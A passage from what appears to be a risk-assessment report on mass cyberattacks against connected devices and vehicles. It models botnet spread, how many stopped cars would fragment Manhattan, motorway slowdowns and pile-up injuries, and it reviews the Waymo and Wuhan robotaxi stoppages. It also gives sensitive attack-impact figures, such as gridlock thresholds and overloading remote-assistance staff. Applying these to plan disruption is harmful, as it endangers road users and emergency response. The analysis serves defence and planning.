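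All these shares are invented, and the last one can change suddenly. If an attacker finds a way past the routers, as Kimwolf's operators did, N rises from 120,000 to 1.2 million even though the number of cameras stays the same. An analyst who treated the router as permanent protection would then underestimate N by a factor of ten. It is safer to calculate N both with and without each barrier.

In workplaces, the same barrier is weaker than it looks. Nearly a quarter of one Infoblox security service's customers had devices on their networks that looked up Kimwolf's domains. This suggests that many of them had a proxy device on their networks through which an outsider could search for other devices, though it does not mean that Kimwolf had infected a quarter of them.

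Counting internet addresses can also overstate the number of infected devices, because providers often give a household a new address. Antonakakis and colleagues saw Mirai's probes come from 55.4 million addresses over seven months, although it never had more than about 600,000 devices at once. They avoided the problem by counting how many devices were probing at the start of each hour. SecurityWeek reports about 12 million addresses a week for Kimwolf, but just over two million infected devices.

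### What slows the spread

Varied software gives a worm fewer targets and also slows a worm that searches at random. If half as many devices have the flaw, each attempt is half as likely to succeed, so a doubling time of 75 minutes becomes 150. Variety can have a larger effect on a worm that spreads between nearby devices. In a city with a threshold of 15,000 lamps, a worm could cross the city if it had 20,000 identical lamps, but not if it had two incompatible makes with 10,000 lamps each. Different keys can have the same effect as different software. Ronen and colleagues point out that a separate update key for each lamp would have stopped their worm, because no lamp could have prepared software that another would accept.

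Devices that are switched off cannot catch or pass on a worm, but they also miss the repair and may become infected when they are switched back on. Ronen and colleagues warned that unsold lamps would have the same problem, since a worm could infect a new lamp before its owner had time to update it.

Proxy companies slowed Kimwolf by blocking access to home networks. IPIDEA, one of the largest, did so on 27 December 2025, and dozens of others followed after Synthient published its findings in January. Kimwolf then broke up into much smaller pieces, according to Krebs on Security. These companies could protect millions of homes without changing the TV boxes, most of which will probably never get an update.

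In the example with 250,000 targets, a patch that protected every remaining device after 15 hours would limit the outbreak to about 4,000 devices. If the patch arrived after 20 hours, the total would be about 52,000, and after 25 hours about 202,000. Few companies can find a flaw, write a patch and deliver it that quickly, so a patch is more likely to prevent the next outbreak than to stop the current one. A patch helps even less against an attack through central command. Subaru repaired its staff website only 16 hours after hearing of the flaw, but an intruder who could send one command to the whole fleet would have finished within minutes.

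## Estimating injuries and gridlock on the roads

An intruder who can command a whole fleet could stop the cars, blocking streets and delaying people for hours, or make them brake hard or speed up, which could cause crashes that injure people. No attacker is known to have done either on a large scale, so the estimates rely on geometry, traffic simulations and injury records from ordinary crashes.

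### How stopped cars close a road

Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, calculated how many disabled cars it takes to close a road if they stop at random positions. The road closes when a stopped car stands in every lane and the stopped cars are too close together for anyone to weave between them. The chance of this follows in four steps:

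1. In dense traffic a car takes up about 7 m of lane, including the gap in front of it. To weave between two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes, a driver needs their centres to be at least twice that distance apart, so s = 14 m.
2. Suppose each of two lanes of length L has one disabled car at a random position. The chance that the cars are more than s apart is (1 − s/L)², so the chance that they block both lanes is 1 − (1 − s/L)² = (s/L)(2 − s/L).
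3. A road with l lanes has l − 1 pairs of neighbouring lanes. If we pick one disabled car from each lane, they close the road only if every neighbouring pair blocks. The chance of that is ((s/L)(2 − s/L))^(l−1).
4. With r disabled cars per kilometre in each lane, a lane contains Lr of them, and there are (Lr)^l ways to pick one from each lane. The road stays open only if none of these combinations closes it.

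The chance that the road is closed is therefore:

P = 1 − [1 − ((s/L)(2 − s/L))^(l−1)]^((Lr)^l)

For a 1 km road with r = 6 cars per lane, s/L is 0.014. If the road has two lanes, a given pair of cars, one from each lane, has a 0.014 × 1.986 ≈ 0.0278 chance of blocking it. There are 6² = 36 such pairs, so the chance that the road is blocked is P = 1 − 0.9722³⁶ ≈ 64 percent. With three lanes, the chance for each combination of three cars falls to 0.0278² ≈ 0.00077, but there are 6³ = 216 combinations, so P is about 15 percent. Six cars per kilometre per lane is less than 5 percent of the cars in bumper-to-bumper traffic.

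| Disabled cars per km per lane | Two lanes | Three lanes | Four lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 64% | 15% | 3% |
| 13 | 99% | 82% | 46% |
| 20 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 97% |

Halving the density from 6 to 3 cuts the chance of closing a two-lane road from 64 to 22 percent, because it leaves a quarter as many pairs. A safeguard that made half the cars ignore a false stop command would therefore prevent more than half of closures.

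The last step treats the combinations as independent although they share cars, but this makes little difference in practice. The formula closely matched the team's traffic simulations, and it did equally well when the team picked cars to disable from real positions recorded on American roads.

Traffic stopped completely in about 85 percent of the simulations on a three-lane road. *When Cyberattacks Bring Traffic to a Halt*, Thomas's summary for the magazine *Physics*, mistakenly gives the figure as 15 percent, which is the share in which traffic kept moving. Neither number is a forecast, because the simulations ranged from no cars disabled to every car disabled.

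### When Manhattan falls apart

Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to a street map of Manhattan. They closed each street with a probability that depended on its length and number of lanes, and checked which junctions were still connected. Up to about 10 disabled cars per kilometre per lane, only small pieces of the network broke off. At about 13, the largest connected area was no longer much bigger than the second largest, so no main network remained for crossing the city. Above about 20, almost every street was closed.

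A density of 13 is equivalent to about a tenth of the cars that would fit bumper to bumper on Manhattan's streets, or about 30 percent of those on the road in moderate traffic. One of the researchers admitted to Thomas that disabling so many would be difficult. But at rush hour, a single company's cars might be enough. Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each made about 10 percent of the vehicles registered in New York State. If all the cars from one of these companies stopped at rush hour, the chance of the city fragmenting would be over 40 percent. If all the cars from two of them stopped, the chance would be over 95 percent.

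At densities below 10, nearly every junction could still reach a hospital and a fire station. Access fell sharply once the network fragmented, and above 30 almost no junctions had access except those where the services were located. The calculation checks only whether a route exists, so a junction counts as having access even if an ambulance needs an hour's detour to reach it. The danger to patients therefore starts at lower densities than these results suggest.

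A smaller attack can also shut down part of the city. In one simulation of Manhattan, disabling 2,500 cars blocked more than 70 percent of the streets in one neighbourhood, although over 95 percent of streets across Manhattan stayed open on average.

Robotaxi fleets are still far too small to fragment a city in this way, though they can jam a few streets where their cars gather. Waymo has about 2.9 cars per square kilometre in Los Angeles. Assuming each square kilometre contains 20 km of traffic lanes, that is about 0.15 cars per kilometre of lane, or roughly a ninetieth of the Manhattan threshold.

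### Testing the assumptions

The formula assumes that cars are spread randomly along a street. In a city, red lights line them up side by side, so a sudden mass stop would leave many of them blocking the whole road. The harm also depends on which streets are blocked. Boeing and Ha (2024), in *Resilient by Design*, simulated disruptions in more than 8,000 urban areas and found that losing the junctions that the most routes depend on does severe damage. Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019) reports that researchers expect cities without a large grid to be more vulnerable than Manhattan, whose grid offers many alternative routes.

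The formula has the opposite error on one-lane streets. With l = 1, it gives a 100 percent chance of closure for any density above zero. At one disabled car per kilometre, only about one in ten 100-metre streets would contain a disabled car, but the model closes them all. At 13 per kilometre, about 27 percent of these streets would still be clear. The model therefore closes one-lane streets at too low a density, and the true threshold could be somewhat above 13 per kilometre.

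Vivek and colleagues also ignore junctions, because they estimate that an extra 20 metres of junction would raise the chance of a blockage by only about 0.0002, or roughly one junction in the whole city. But their example is a 1 km road with 15 disabled cars per lane, which already has a 99.8 percent chance of being blocked under their formula, so extra length can barely raise it. For a 100-metre block with two lanes at the threshold density, the same 20 metres raises the chance from about 40 to 45 percent. That would mean about 500 more blockages across Manhattan's roughly 10,000 junctions.

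A stopped car in a junction can also block several streets at once. *A simulation framework for automotive cybersecurity risk assessment* (Jayaratne, Kamtam and colleagues, 2024) simulated a single car whose engine cut out at a crossroads with traffic lights. The junction locked up in 47 to 74 seconds on average if the car was going straight on. A left turn in British traffic crosses fewer other paths, so the junction took about three to eight minutes to lock up if the car was turning left, depending on how busy the road was. The same fault on a three-lane motorway carrying 1,000 vehicles per hour per lane reduced the average speed from 108 to 85 km/h but caused no collisions.

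The Manhattan estimate also describes a single moment, so it leaves out the queues that form behind closed streets and spill into open ones. In follow-up simulations on a grid of one-lane roads, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues found in *Cascading dynamic slowdowns around hacked vehicles* that even a low share of hacked cars caused serious gridlock if they stayed in place long enough. A single stopped car closes a one-lane road, so this result probably overstates how quickly gridlock would spread in a city with wider streets.

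The model also leaves out towing. On the two-lane road with six disabled cars per lane, the average number of blocking pairs is 36 × 0.0278 ≈ 1, so pushing one of the 12 cars aside could often reopen the road, provided that someone can reach it and its wheels turn. With 13 disabled cars per lane, the average would be nearly five blocking pairs among 26 cars.

The least realistic assumption is that every car of a make carries out the command. Suppose that one company's cars reach the threshold of 13 per kilometre per lane, at which the city fragments, but only 60 percent are connected and 70 percent of those carry out the command (both percentages are invented). Then 13 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 5.5 cars per kilometre per lane would stop. That is just above the density of 5 at which Vivek and colleagues expect disruptive jams to begin, but far below the threshold for fragmentation.

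The researchers describe their threshold as an upper bound on the number of cars an attacker would need, mainly because it leaves out queues and deliberate choices of location. However, their treatment of one-lane streets, towing and disobedient cars tends to understate that number. A density of 13 is therefore a reasonable order of magnitude for the stopped cars that could split a dense city, but a lower density is not necessarily safe.

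### Measuring the delay on a motorway

A traffic simulation can also measure how much an attack slows traffic. Jayaratne, Lu and colleagues run each simulation with and without the attack and compare the two (*A quantitative methodology for systemic impact assessment of cyber threats*, *Computers & Security*, 2026). Their speed ratio is the average speed during the attack divided by the average speed without it, and their flow ratio does the same for the number of vehicles passing per hour. They class a ratio of at least 0.75 as a negligible impact, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.25 to 0.5 as major, and anything lower as severe.

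The method is meant to fill a gap in ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's standard for assessing cyber risk, which focuses on individual vehicles and depends heavily on the assessor's judgement. The method estimates the consequences of a successful attack, but not how likely one is.

In one scenario, hacked cars stop side by side on a four-lane stretch of the M25, the motorway around London, during the afternoon peak. The normal flow is 7,167 vehicles per hour, according to traffic data from the real road. The table gives averages over the 3 km behind the blockage during the first hour.

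| Lanes blocked | Speed ratio | Flow ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.59 |

One stopped car causes almost no delay because traffic goes around it. If three stopped cars each block a lane, about 41 percent of the normal flow, or 2,900 vehicles, does not get through in the first hour. If those vehicles wait in a queue that grows steadily, the delay in that hour is about ½ × 2,900 ≈ 1,470 vehicle-hours, or about 490 per stopped car.

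But the three cars have to stop almost level with one another to do this. Two cars stopped at random in neighbouring lanes of a 3 km stretch would be within 14 metres of each other less than 1 percent of the time. A few hacked cars are therefore unlikely to close most of a motorway unless the attacker knows exactly where they are.

### False messages from the roadside

An attacker could also slow traffic without stopping any cars. In another scenario from Jayaratne and colleagues, an attacker takes over a roadside transmitter that sends speed limits to automated cars on a two-lane motorway. Over two hours, the attacker lowers the limit from 70 mph to 50, 40 and then 30, and finally announces a false lane closure. The automated cars always follow the messages, which human drivers do not receive.

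| Automated cars | Speed ratio within range (1 km) | Speed ratio including the 2 km behind |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 40% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 60% | 0.58 | 0.79 |

The effect grows with the share of automated cars, but far less than proportionally. The average speed within range of the transmitter falls by 31 percent when 20 percent of cars are automated, and by 42 percent when 60 percent are, probably because a few slow cars on a two-lane road hold up everyone behind them. Heavier traffic also makes the attack worse. With 60 percent automated cars, the speed loss is 36 percent at 500 vehicles per hour per lane and 48 percent at 2,000.

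The rating depends on how much road the analyst includes. All three cases count as moderate within the transmitter's range, but as negligible when the calculation includes the 2 km behind it. An authority comparing two attacks would have to use the same area and time for both. It would also have to convert the ratios into hours lost, because a small slowdown on a busy road can delay drivers by more hours in total than a large one on a quiet road.

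### Checking the injury table

The remaining scenario in *A quantitative methodology for systemic impact assessment of cyber threats* is about injuries. An attacker makes one car brake as hard as it can on a motorway with a 70 mph limit and 1,800 vehicles per hour in each lane. Six cars behind run into the stopped traffic, bringing the number of vehicles involved to seven.

To estimate the injuries, Jayaratne and colleagues work out each car's delta-v, the change in its speed during the collision. They convert this into a chance of death using curves fitted to American crash records from 2010 to 2015, and into a severity class. For two cars travelling in the same direction that do not bounce apart, their equation reduces to:

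delta-v of car 1 = m₂/(m₁ + m₂) × closing speed

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two cars, and the closing speed is the difference between their speeds just before the collision. If the cars have equal mass, each has a delta-v of half the closing speed. For example, if one hits the other at 92 km/h while the other is stationary, both move on at 46 km/h, so each has a delta-v of 46 km/h. But the paper's table gives both cars a delta-v of 92 km/h, and it also uses the full collision speed in the other five cases.

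The paper does not explain this or give any masses. Unequal masses could not explain the first collision, because under the equation the two delta-vs must add up to the closing speed of 92 km/h, and those in the table add up to 184 km/h. Both cars could change speed by 92 km/h only if they were equally heavy and bounced apart perfectly. But the paper assumes no bounce, and it cites research that puts the real bounce at 10 to 30 percent of a perfect one.

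Recalculating with the paper's own injury curves and equal masses gives much lower risks:

| Car | Delta-v in the paper | Chance of death | Delta-v with equal masses | Chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked car, hit from behind | 92 km/h | 66% | 46 km/h | 0.3% |
| Car 1 | 92 km/h | 48% | 46 km/h | 1.0% |
| Car 2 | 79 km/h | 21% | 39.5 km/h | 0.6% |
| Car 3 | 74 km/h | 14% | 37 km/h | 0.4% |
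| Car 4 | 64 km/h | 6% | 32 km/h | 0.3% |
| Car 5 | 60 km/h | 4% | 30 km/h | 0.2% |
| Car 6 | 51 km/h | 2% | 25.5 km/h | 0.1% |

With one person in each car, expected deaths fall from 1.6 to about 0.03, a factor of more than 50. The expected number of people seriously or fatally injured falls from about 3.9 to 0.3. The risk drops much more than the speed because the curves are steep in this range.

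The table in the paper also contradicts its own severity thresholds. A frontal impact counts as severe, the worst class, from 68 km/h and as major from 47 km/h. The impacts at 79 and 74 km/h should therefore be severe, but the paper rates them as major, and it rates the one at 51 km/h as moderate instead of major. These mistakes understate the harm, while the error in delta-v overstates it:

| Calculation | Severe | Major | Moderate |
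|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Published delta-v, correct thresholds | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Delta-v with equal masses, correct thresholds | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Halving every delta-v may slightly underestimate it for the later cars. If the cars already in the pile-up are jammed together, the next one hits something heavier than itself and loses more than half its speed. In the most extreme case, where the pile acts as a single solid object, four of the seven cars fall in the major class and expected deaths are about 0.1, still one-sixteenth of what the published figures imply. Some bounce would raise the risk, as would a second impact from behind, which the table omits for the cars in the middle.

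The simulation is still a useful example of how one hacked car can start a chain of collisions, but after the correction, a typical result would be several people injured and probably no deaths. The scenario doesn't include lorries, motorcycles or passengers without seat belts, which would make the outcome worse.

### False messages between cars

Automated cars can also share their speed and position so that they can follow one another more closely in a group called a platoon. Several recent simulations tested what happens when an attacker falsifies the shared data.

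Silwal, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated nine cars in a single lane with a target speed of 36 km/h. They assumed that an attacker had compromised both the radio messages and the fifth car's own sensors. When false data made the cars ahead appear 80 metres farther away than they were, the fifth car sped up and hit the fourth 53 seconds later. When false data made it slow down, nobody crashed, but the car behind reached the 600-metre mark 3.87 seconds late. Directly forcing the fifth car to brake raised that delay to 11.43 seconds.

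The study concludes that making a car accelerate is more dangerous than making it brake. This holds for slow traffic in which every car reacts instantly, as in the simulation. A braking car caused the seven-car pile-up on the motorway because the traffic was much faster and the braking much harder. When only one car in the platoon was attacked, the collisions would probably have been mild. A car with a target speed of 36 km/h cannot hit an equally heavy one with a delta-v above 18 km/h, which is below the 21 km/h at which Jayaratne and colleagues start counting light injuries.

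The number and position of the hacked cars also matter. Li, Liu and Yang (2025), in *Conceptualizing and Modeling Communication-Based Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles*, put ten cars on a circular road 300 metres long and tried six attacks, each lasting up to 30 seconds:

| Attack | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Data meant for another car | none |
| Slightly false speed from the motion sensor | none |
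| Delayed data meant for another car | none |
| Delayed data | only when two neighbouring cars were attacked |
| Speed reading frozen at one value | only when two neighbouring cars were attacked |
| Cars directly ahead made invisible | in every scenario |

As the fleet grew, a fleet-wide attack would affect neighbouring cars more often, so a larger share of situations would be dangerous. Adding a second attack did not always make things worse. Delayed data caused collisions on its own, but not when the data also came from the wrong car.

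The ratings depend partly on the settings. The false speed reading differed from the true one by at most 0.2 percent, so its harmlessness is weak evidence that a stronger attack would be harmless too. Electric cars were steadier than petrol and diesel cars in most tests, but when the cars ahead became invisible, the electric cars crashed after 3 seconds and the petrol and diesel cars after 29. A likely reason is that the simulated electric cars could accelerate more than three times as hard, which helps them recover from small disturbances but also means they reach an unseen car sooner.

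These differences determine whether an attack is detected in time. In *Assessment of Cyberattack Detection-Isolation Algorithm for CAV Platoons Using SUMO* (2025), false data sent to the eighth car of a platoon caused a disturbance that grew from car to car. The detection system raised an alarm within 8 seconds, which would have been early enough for the crash after 53 seconds but too late for the one after 3 seconds. The simulations use different cars and speeds, so the comparison is rough. An alarm must also trigger a safe response, such as keeping a longer distance and relying on the car's own sensors.

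Counting collisions can also hide what an attack does. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) traces each false message from the sender through the receiving car's controller to that car's movement. Seventeen collisions were associated with false speed reports. Seven were associated with a combination of attacks, yet the total under that combination was 66, the same as without any attack. The false messages must have changed the traffic enough to prevent other collisions. These simulated cars also crash often without an attack, so the counts should not be used to predict accidents on real roads.

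### Why stopping and crashing need separate estimates

Stopping many cars at once does the most harm under different conditions from crashing them. Gridlock is worst in heavy rush-hour traffic, when there are many cars per kilometre and emergency crews cannot get through. But cars move slowly in that traffic, so a collision is less likely to kill anyone. Crashes are worst on busy roads where traffic is still moving fast. An estimate that adds the worst gridlock to the worst pile-ups would overstate the harm, because the two cannot happen on the same road in the same hour.

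The arithmetic is different too. Multiplying the number of cars by an average harm fails for cars stopped on the same streets, but it works for crashes that happen far apart, because they have little effect on one another:

expected deaths ≈ cars commanded × share that obey at high speed × chance of a pile-up × deaths per pile-up

Suppose that 10,000 cars brake hard on motorways and one in ten causes a pile-up like the simulated one. The total is 30 deaths at 0.03 deaths per pile-up, 100 at 0.1, and 1,600 at the 1.6 implied by the published table. The number of cars and the one-in-ten rate are invented, but the range shows how much one mistake in delta-v can change a national estimate. The calculation fails when hacked cars are so close together that their pile-ups merge, or when the first crashes slow the traffic behind them.

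Attackers may be able to stop many cars at once using only commands that the manufacturer already offers, but to crash many cars they usually need to change the software or feed the cars false data. An analyst should therefore estimate the likelihood and harm of each attack separately. The harms can still overlap, because crashed cars also block lanes.

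## Checking the estimates against robotaxi fleets that stopped

Nobody has reported an attack that stopped a robotaxi fleet, but large numbers of robotaxis have stopped at once on at least two occasions. Waymo's cars stopped in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. No evidence has emerged that an attacker caused either event. A stopped car blocks a lane whatever the cause, so both events can be used to test the gridlock estimates.

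### San Francisco, December 2025

A fire at a substation cut the power to about a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, the car first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can cross, and it waits until someone answers. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gives this timeline:

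- **12:00:** The first signals fail, and the cars cross without notable trouble.
- **15:00:** Waymo starts calling cars back to the depot because some of its own buildings have lost power.
- **17:00:** Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual level. Answers take longer, and some cars stand waiting at junctions.
- **17:55:** Waymo suspends the service and tries to get its cars off the streets.

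Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that outside experts at first suspected the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and their remote assistants. Waymo instead blames the number of requests the cars sent to the assistants. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The company has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

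Spread evenly over 11 hours, 7,000 crossings is about 11 a minute, so 11 people could have dealt with them all if each had taken a minute. To have overwhelmed the staff, the requests must have bunched together or taken longer than that, or the staff must have been busy with other cars.

A simple calculation shows how quickly such a system can become overloaded. Suppose 20 assistants serve the affected area, each answer takes one minute, and each car drives for 20 minutes between requests (all invented numbers). They can answer 20 requests a minute, which keeps 20 × 20 = 400 cars driving while another 20 are getting an answer. If requests arrive evenly, a fleet of 420 cars has no queue. Each additional car adds one stopped car to the queue, so a fleet of 829 has 409 cars waiting at any moment.

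An attacker could therefore stop many cars without being able to command any of them, by triggering more requests for help than the staff can handle.

### How many cars stalled

According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its robotaxis spent some time in the San Francisco blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car that can't proceed without outside help, an average of 1.9 per car. Waymo first refused to release the number of stops, calling it a trade secret. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) says that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, but that figure is a count of stops. It can't be a count of cars if Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, is right that Waymo had only 800 to 1,000 cars in the city.

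More than 96 percent of the 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the rest by hand, fewer than 64 in all, which agrees with the city's count of at least 63. The number of cars that blocked traffic for a long time may be lower, because some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way. Some of the stops, such as waits in ordinary traffic jams, had nothing to do with dark signals. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, so together they lasted at least 53 car-hours, but Waymo declined to tell the city how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

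A few of the 829 cars did the most serious harm. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars (about 0.4 percent) directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

The city's emergency staff could not get through to the company either. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved themselves. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, told a hearing that her colleagues were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles".

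The blackout would have jammed the streets even without robotaxis, so the cars caused only part of that evening's congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began.

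Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden surges in requests, and it can mark a region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Frances Wang, 2026) reports that the company can now also send instructions to the whole fleet, so that cars at dark signals don't have to send requests. This should prevent the same overload, but it gives an intruder in the backend another way to influence every car at once.

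### Wuhan, March 2026

The traffic lights in Wuhan were working when Apollo Go robotaxis stopped there. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that the cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some stood in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing (TechNode, 2026). In a video quoted by GDN Online, a traffic police officer put the number at at least 100. Apollo Go had over 1,000 cars in the city in late 2024, according to an AI-generated summary on Caixin's page. If the fleet was still that size, perhaps a tenth of it stopped in traffic, but it isn't clear how many of the other cars were on the road at the time.

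Stopping on an elevated expressway is much less safe than stopping on a side street. Wang Zhen's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that Lu Guanggu's 20-minute trip took nearly two hours when his car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Customer service did not answer his calls, and after about half an hour a recorded voice blamed a "network issue". The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the traffic rushing past. *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (金融科技日报, 2026) reports that another passenger's emergency call went through within seconds, and that he got out and walked away.

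Police reported no injuries, but videos showed other vehicles running into the back of stopped robotaxis, and Tech Brew (2026) also mentions some collisions. These collisions are compatible with the police account. If a car hits a stationary car of the same weight at an assumed 60 km/h, each undergoes a change in speed (delta-v) of 30 km/h. On the injury curves used for the motorway pile-up, someone in the striking car then has about a 0.2 percent chance of dying. A few such collisions would probably kill nobody, but they could cause minor injuries that police did not report.

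In a preliminary finding, the police attributed the stoppage to a system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang Zhen that the cars had more likely lost contact with the backend than suffered a fault in their driving software. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, a commentary published by ifeng in July 2026, presents this explanation as fact but cites no official finding. Wuhan's transport bureau had promised to publish the results of its investigation. By early September, Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

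### Months without service

The cars blocked the roads for hours, but the consequences lasted for months. Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, reports that Chinese regulators then stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles. The freeze kept every operator in the country from adding robotaxis, starting new tests or expanding to another city.

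Regulators finished an industry-wide safety review in late June and gradually resumed issuing permits, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Wuhan residents could order rides again in some outlying districts from August. Around mid-November, local officials described road tests in one of these districts as preparation for a phased return of the commercial service, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026).

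Apollo Go's cars in Wuhan each made up to 20 trips a day. If 1,000 cars stood idle for 120 days, the service lost at most 1,000 × 20 × 120 = 2.4 million trips, and probably far fewer, since 20 was a peak. As with the German army's grounded drones, the loss depended more on how long the investigation lasted than on how long the fault did. An estimate that ends when the last car leaves the road would leave out all of these trips.

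### Vehicles that someone stopped or misdirected on purpose

Most of the cars that attackers have immobilised were parked. In February 2010, more than 100 drivers in Austin, Texas, had cars that would not start or horns that kept sounding. Their dealer, Texas Auto Center, had fitted the cars with a device that let it block the ignition if customers fell behind on their payments. Police charged a 20-year-old whom the dealer had recently dismissed, and said he had used a former colleague's password (Carlton, 2010, *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*).

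The man allegedly began with customers he knew by name. He then found a list of all 1,100 equipped cars and worked through it alphabetically, according to a *Wired* report that Schneier quotes in *Disabling Cars by Remote Control*. He got through about a tenth of the list. He could have reached every car if the system had let him select them all at once.

People missed work and paid for tow trucks, but the cars did not block any roads, because the device only kept them from starting. This kind of harm grows in proportion to the number of cars, so multiplying that number by the average loss per car gives a good estimate. The same method works for the attack on Intoxalock's breath-test locks, which also kept parked cars from starting.

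The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010) reports that the dealer first mistook the attack for a technical fault, and that the trouble stopped only when the dealer reset its passwords. The first explanation of a mass failure is therefore weak evidence of its cause. An operator that assumes a fault may also leave the intruder's access open while its engineers look for a bug.

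On 1 September 2022, somebody jammed traffic in Moscow without disabling any cars. They flooded Yandex Taxi drivers with false orders that sent them all to the same district. Anonymous, a loose collective of activist hackers, claimed responsibility. Yandex said drivers were stuck for at least 40 minutes, and *Forbes* put the length of the jam at over two hours (Euronews, 2022).

In a statement quoted by Carscoops, Yandex mentioned "several dozen drivers", though some headlines reported hundreds of taxis. Several dozen could be enough to cause a jam, since 40 taxis in dense traffic, at 7 metres each, form a queue of 280 metres. The same 40 cars spread at random over Moscow would hardly have slowed anyone down. A dispatch system sends cars to a particular place, so an attacker who can place false orders needs far fewer cars than one who can only stop them wherever they happen to be.

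### Far below the Manhattan threshold

In the simulations of Manhattan, the street network broke into disconnected parts at about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane. To compare the real events with that figure, we again assume that each square kilometre of city contains 20 km of traffic lanes, and that San Francisco's blackout covered a third of the city, or about 40 square kilometres. Apollo Go's service area in Wuhan was about 3,000 square kilometres.

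| Stopped cars | Cars per km of lane | Share of the Manhattan threshold |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, if all 829 had stopped at once | about 1.0 | 8% |
| San Francisco, the 63 retrieved by hand | about 0.08 | 0.6% |
| Wuhan, 100 cars | about 0.002 | 0.01% |

The cars were more tightly clustered in some places than the averages indicate. In San Francisco, a resident saw five Waymos crowding the junction outside his flat, and in Wuhan many of the cars stopped on a few main roads. But both cities stayed far from the threshold at which a street network breaks up, so neither event can confirm or refute that threshold.

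The stoppages show that the threshold is the wrong measure for emergencies, because an ambulance can lose 40 minutes while almost every street in the city is open. The number of stops is more useful. San Francisco had three known obstructions of emergency crews during a blackout, or about one per 530 stops. At that rate, a fleet ten times as large would have caused about 30. The rate could easily be several times too high or too low, because it comes from only three cases and emergency crews were unusually busy during the blackout.

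An attack on an ordinary carmaker's connected cars could come much closer to the threshold. If the company had two million such cars and 5 percent were on the road (invented numbers), a false stop command could reach 100,000 moving cars, or 25 times Waymo's fleet. Unlike robotaxis, these cars would have drivers, who could push them aside if the wheels still turned.

### Too few staff and too few tow trucks

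In the Manhattan model, a stopped car is an obstacle that stays in place. In San Francisco, most of the cars moved on once an assistant answered, so the harm depended largely on how long they waited. But in an attack, the intruder would not release the cars, and the operator might have to shut down the channel it normally uses to restart them. Far more than 4 percent of the stops could then end with a tow truck.

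Crews in San Francisco retrieved at least 63 cars. If they did most of this work between 5 p.m. and 11 p.m., they cleared about 10 an hour. They might have worked faster if more cars had needed retrieval, so the table compares that rate with the 100 an hour assumed earlier for a mass stop. As before, the total blockage is N²/(2r) for N cars cleared at r cars per hour.

| Cars cleared per hour | Time to clear 829 cars | Total blockage |
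|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83 hours | about 34,000 car-hours |
| 100 | 8 hours | about 3,400 car-hours |

The harm differs by a factor of ten although the attack is the same. Estimating the effect of an attack that stops cars therefore requires knowing how many cars the operator can tow in an hour, as well as how many it owns. Traffic jams also slow the tow trucks, so the towing rate is likely to be lowest when the most cars are stopped in the road.

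Responders also depend on one another. SFCTA reports that the surge in requests from cars also delayed answers on the first responders' hotline. Firefighters who cannot reach the operator may have to move a car themselves, which takes them away from other calls. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, published a call for emergency planning that covers lost communications and overwhelmed assistants and retrieval crews together. Koopman's example was an earthquake, which could leave thousands of robotaxis stopped on roads the city needs for rescue work.

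## Following the harm into power grids and the internet

In San Francisco, a power cut stopped the robotaxis. Harm could also spread from devices to the power grid and the internet, because hijacked devices draw electricity and send traffic through networks that millions of other people use. Counting only the devices would miss this harm, but it is easy to exaggerate the harm by assuming that each failure automatically causes the next.

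### When two networks need each other

A power grid needs a communication network to control it, and the communication network needs electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, worked out what such mutual dependence does to a failure. In their model, every point in network A depends on one point in network B, and the other way round. A failure then spreads in stages:

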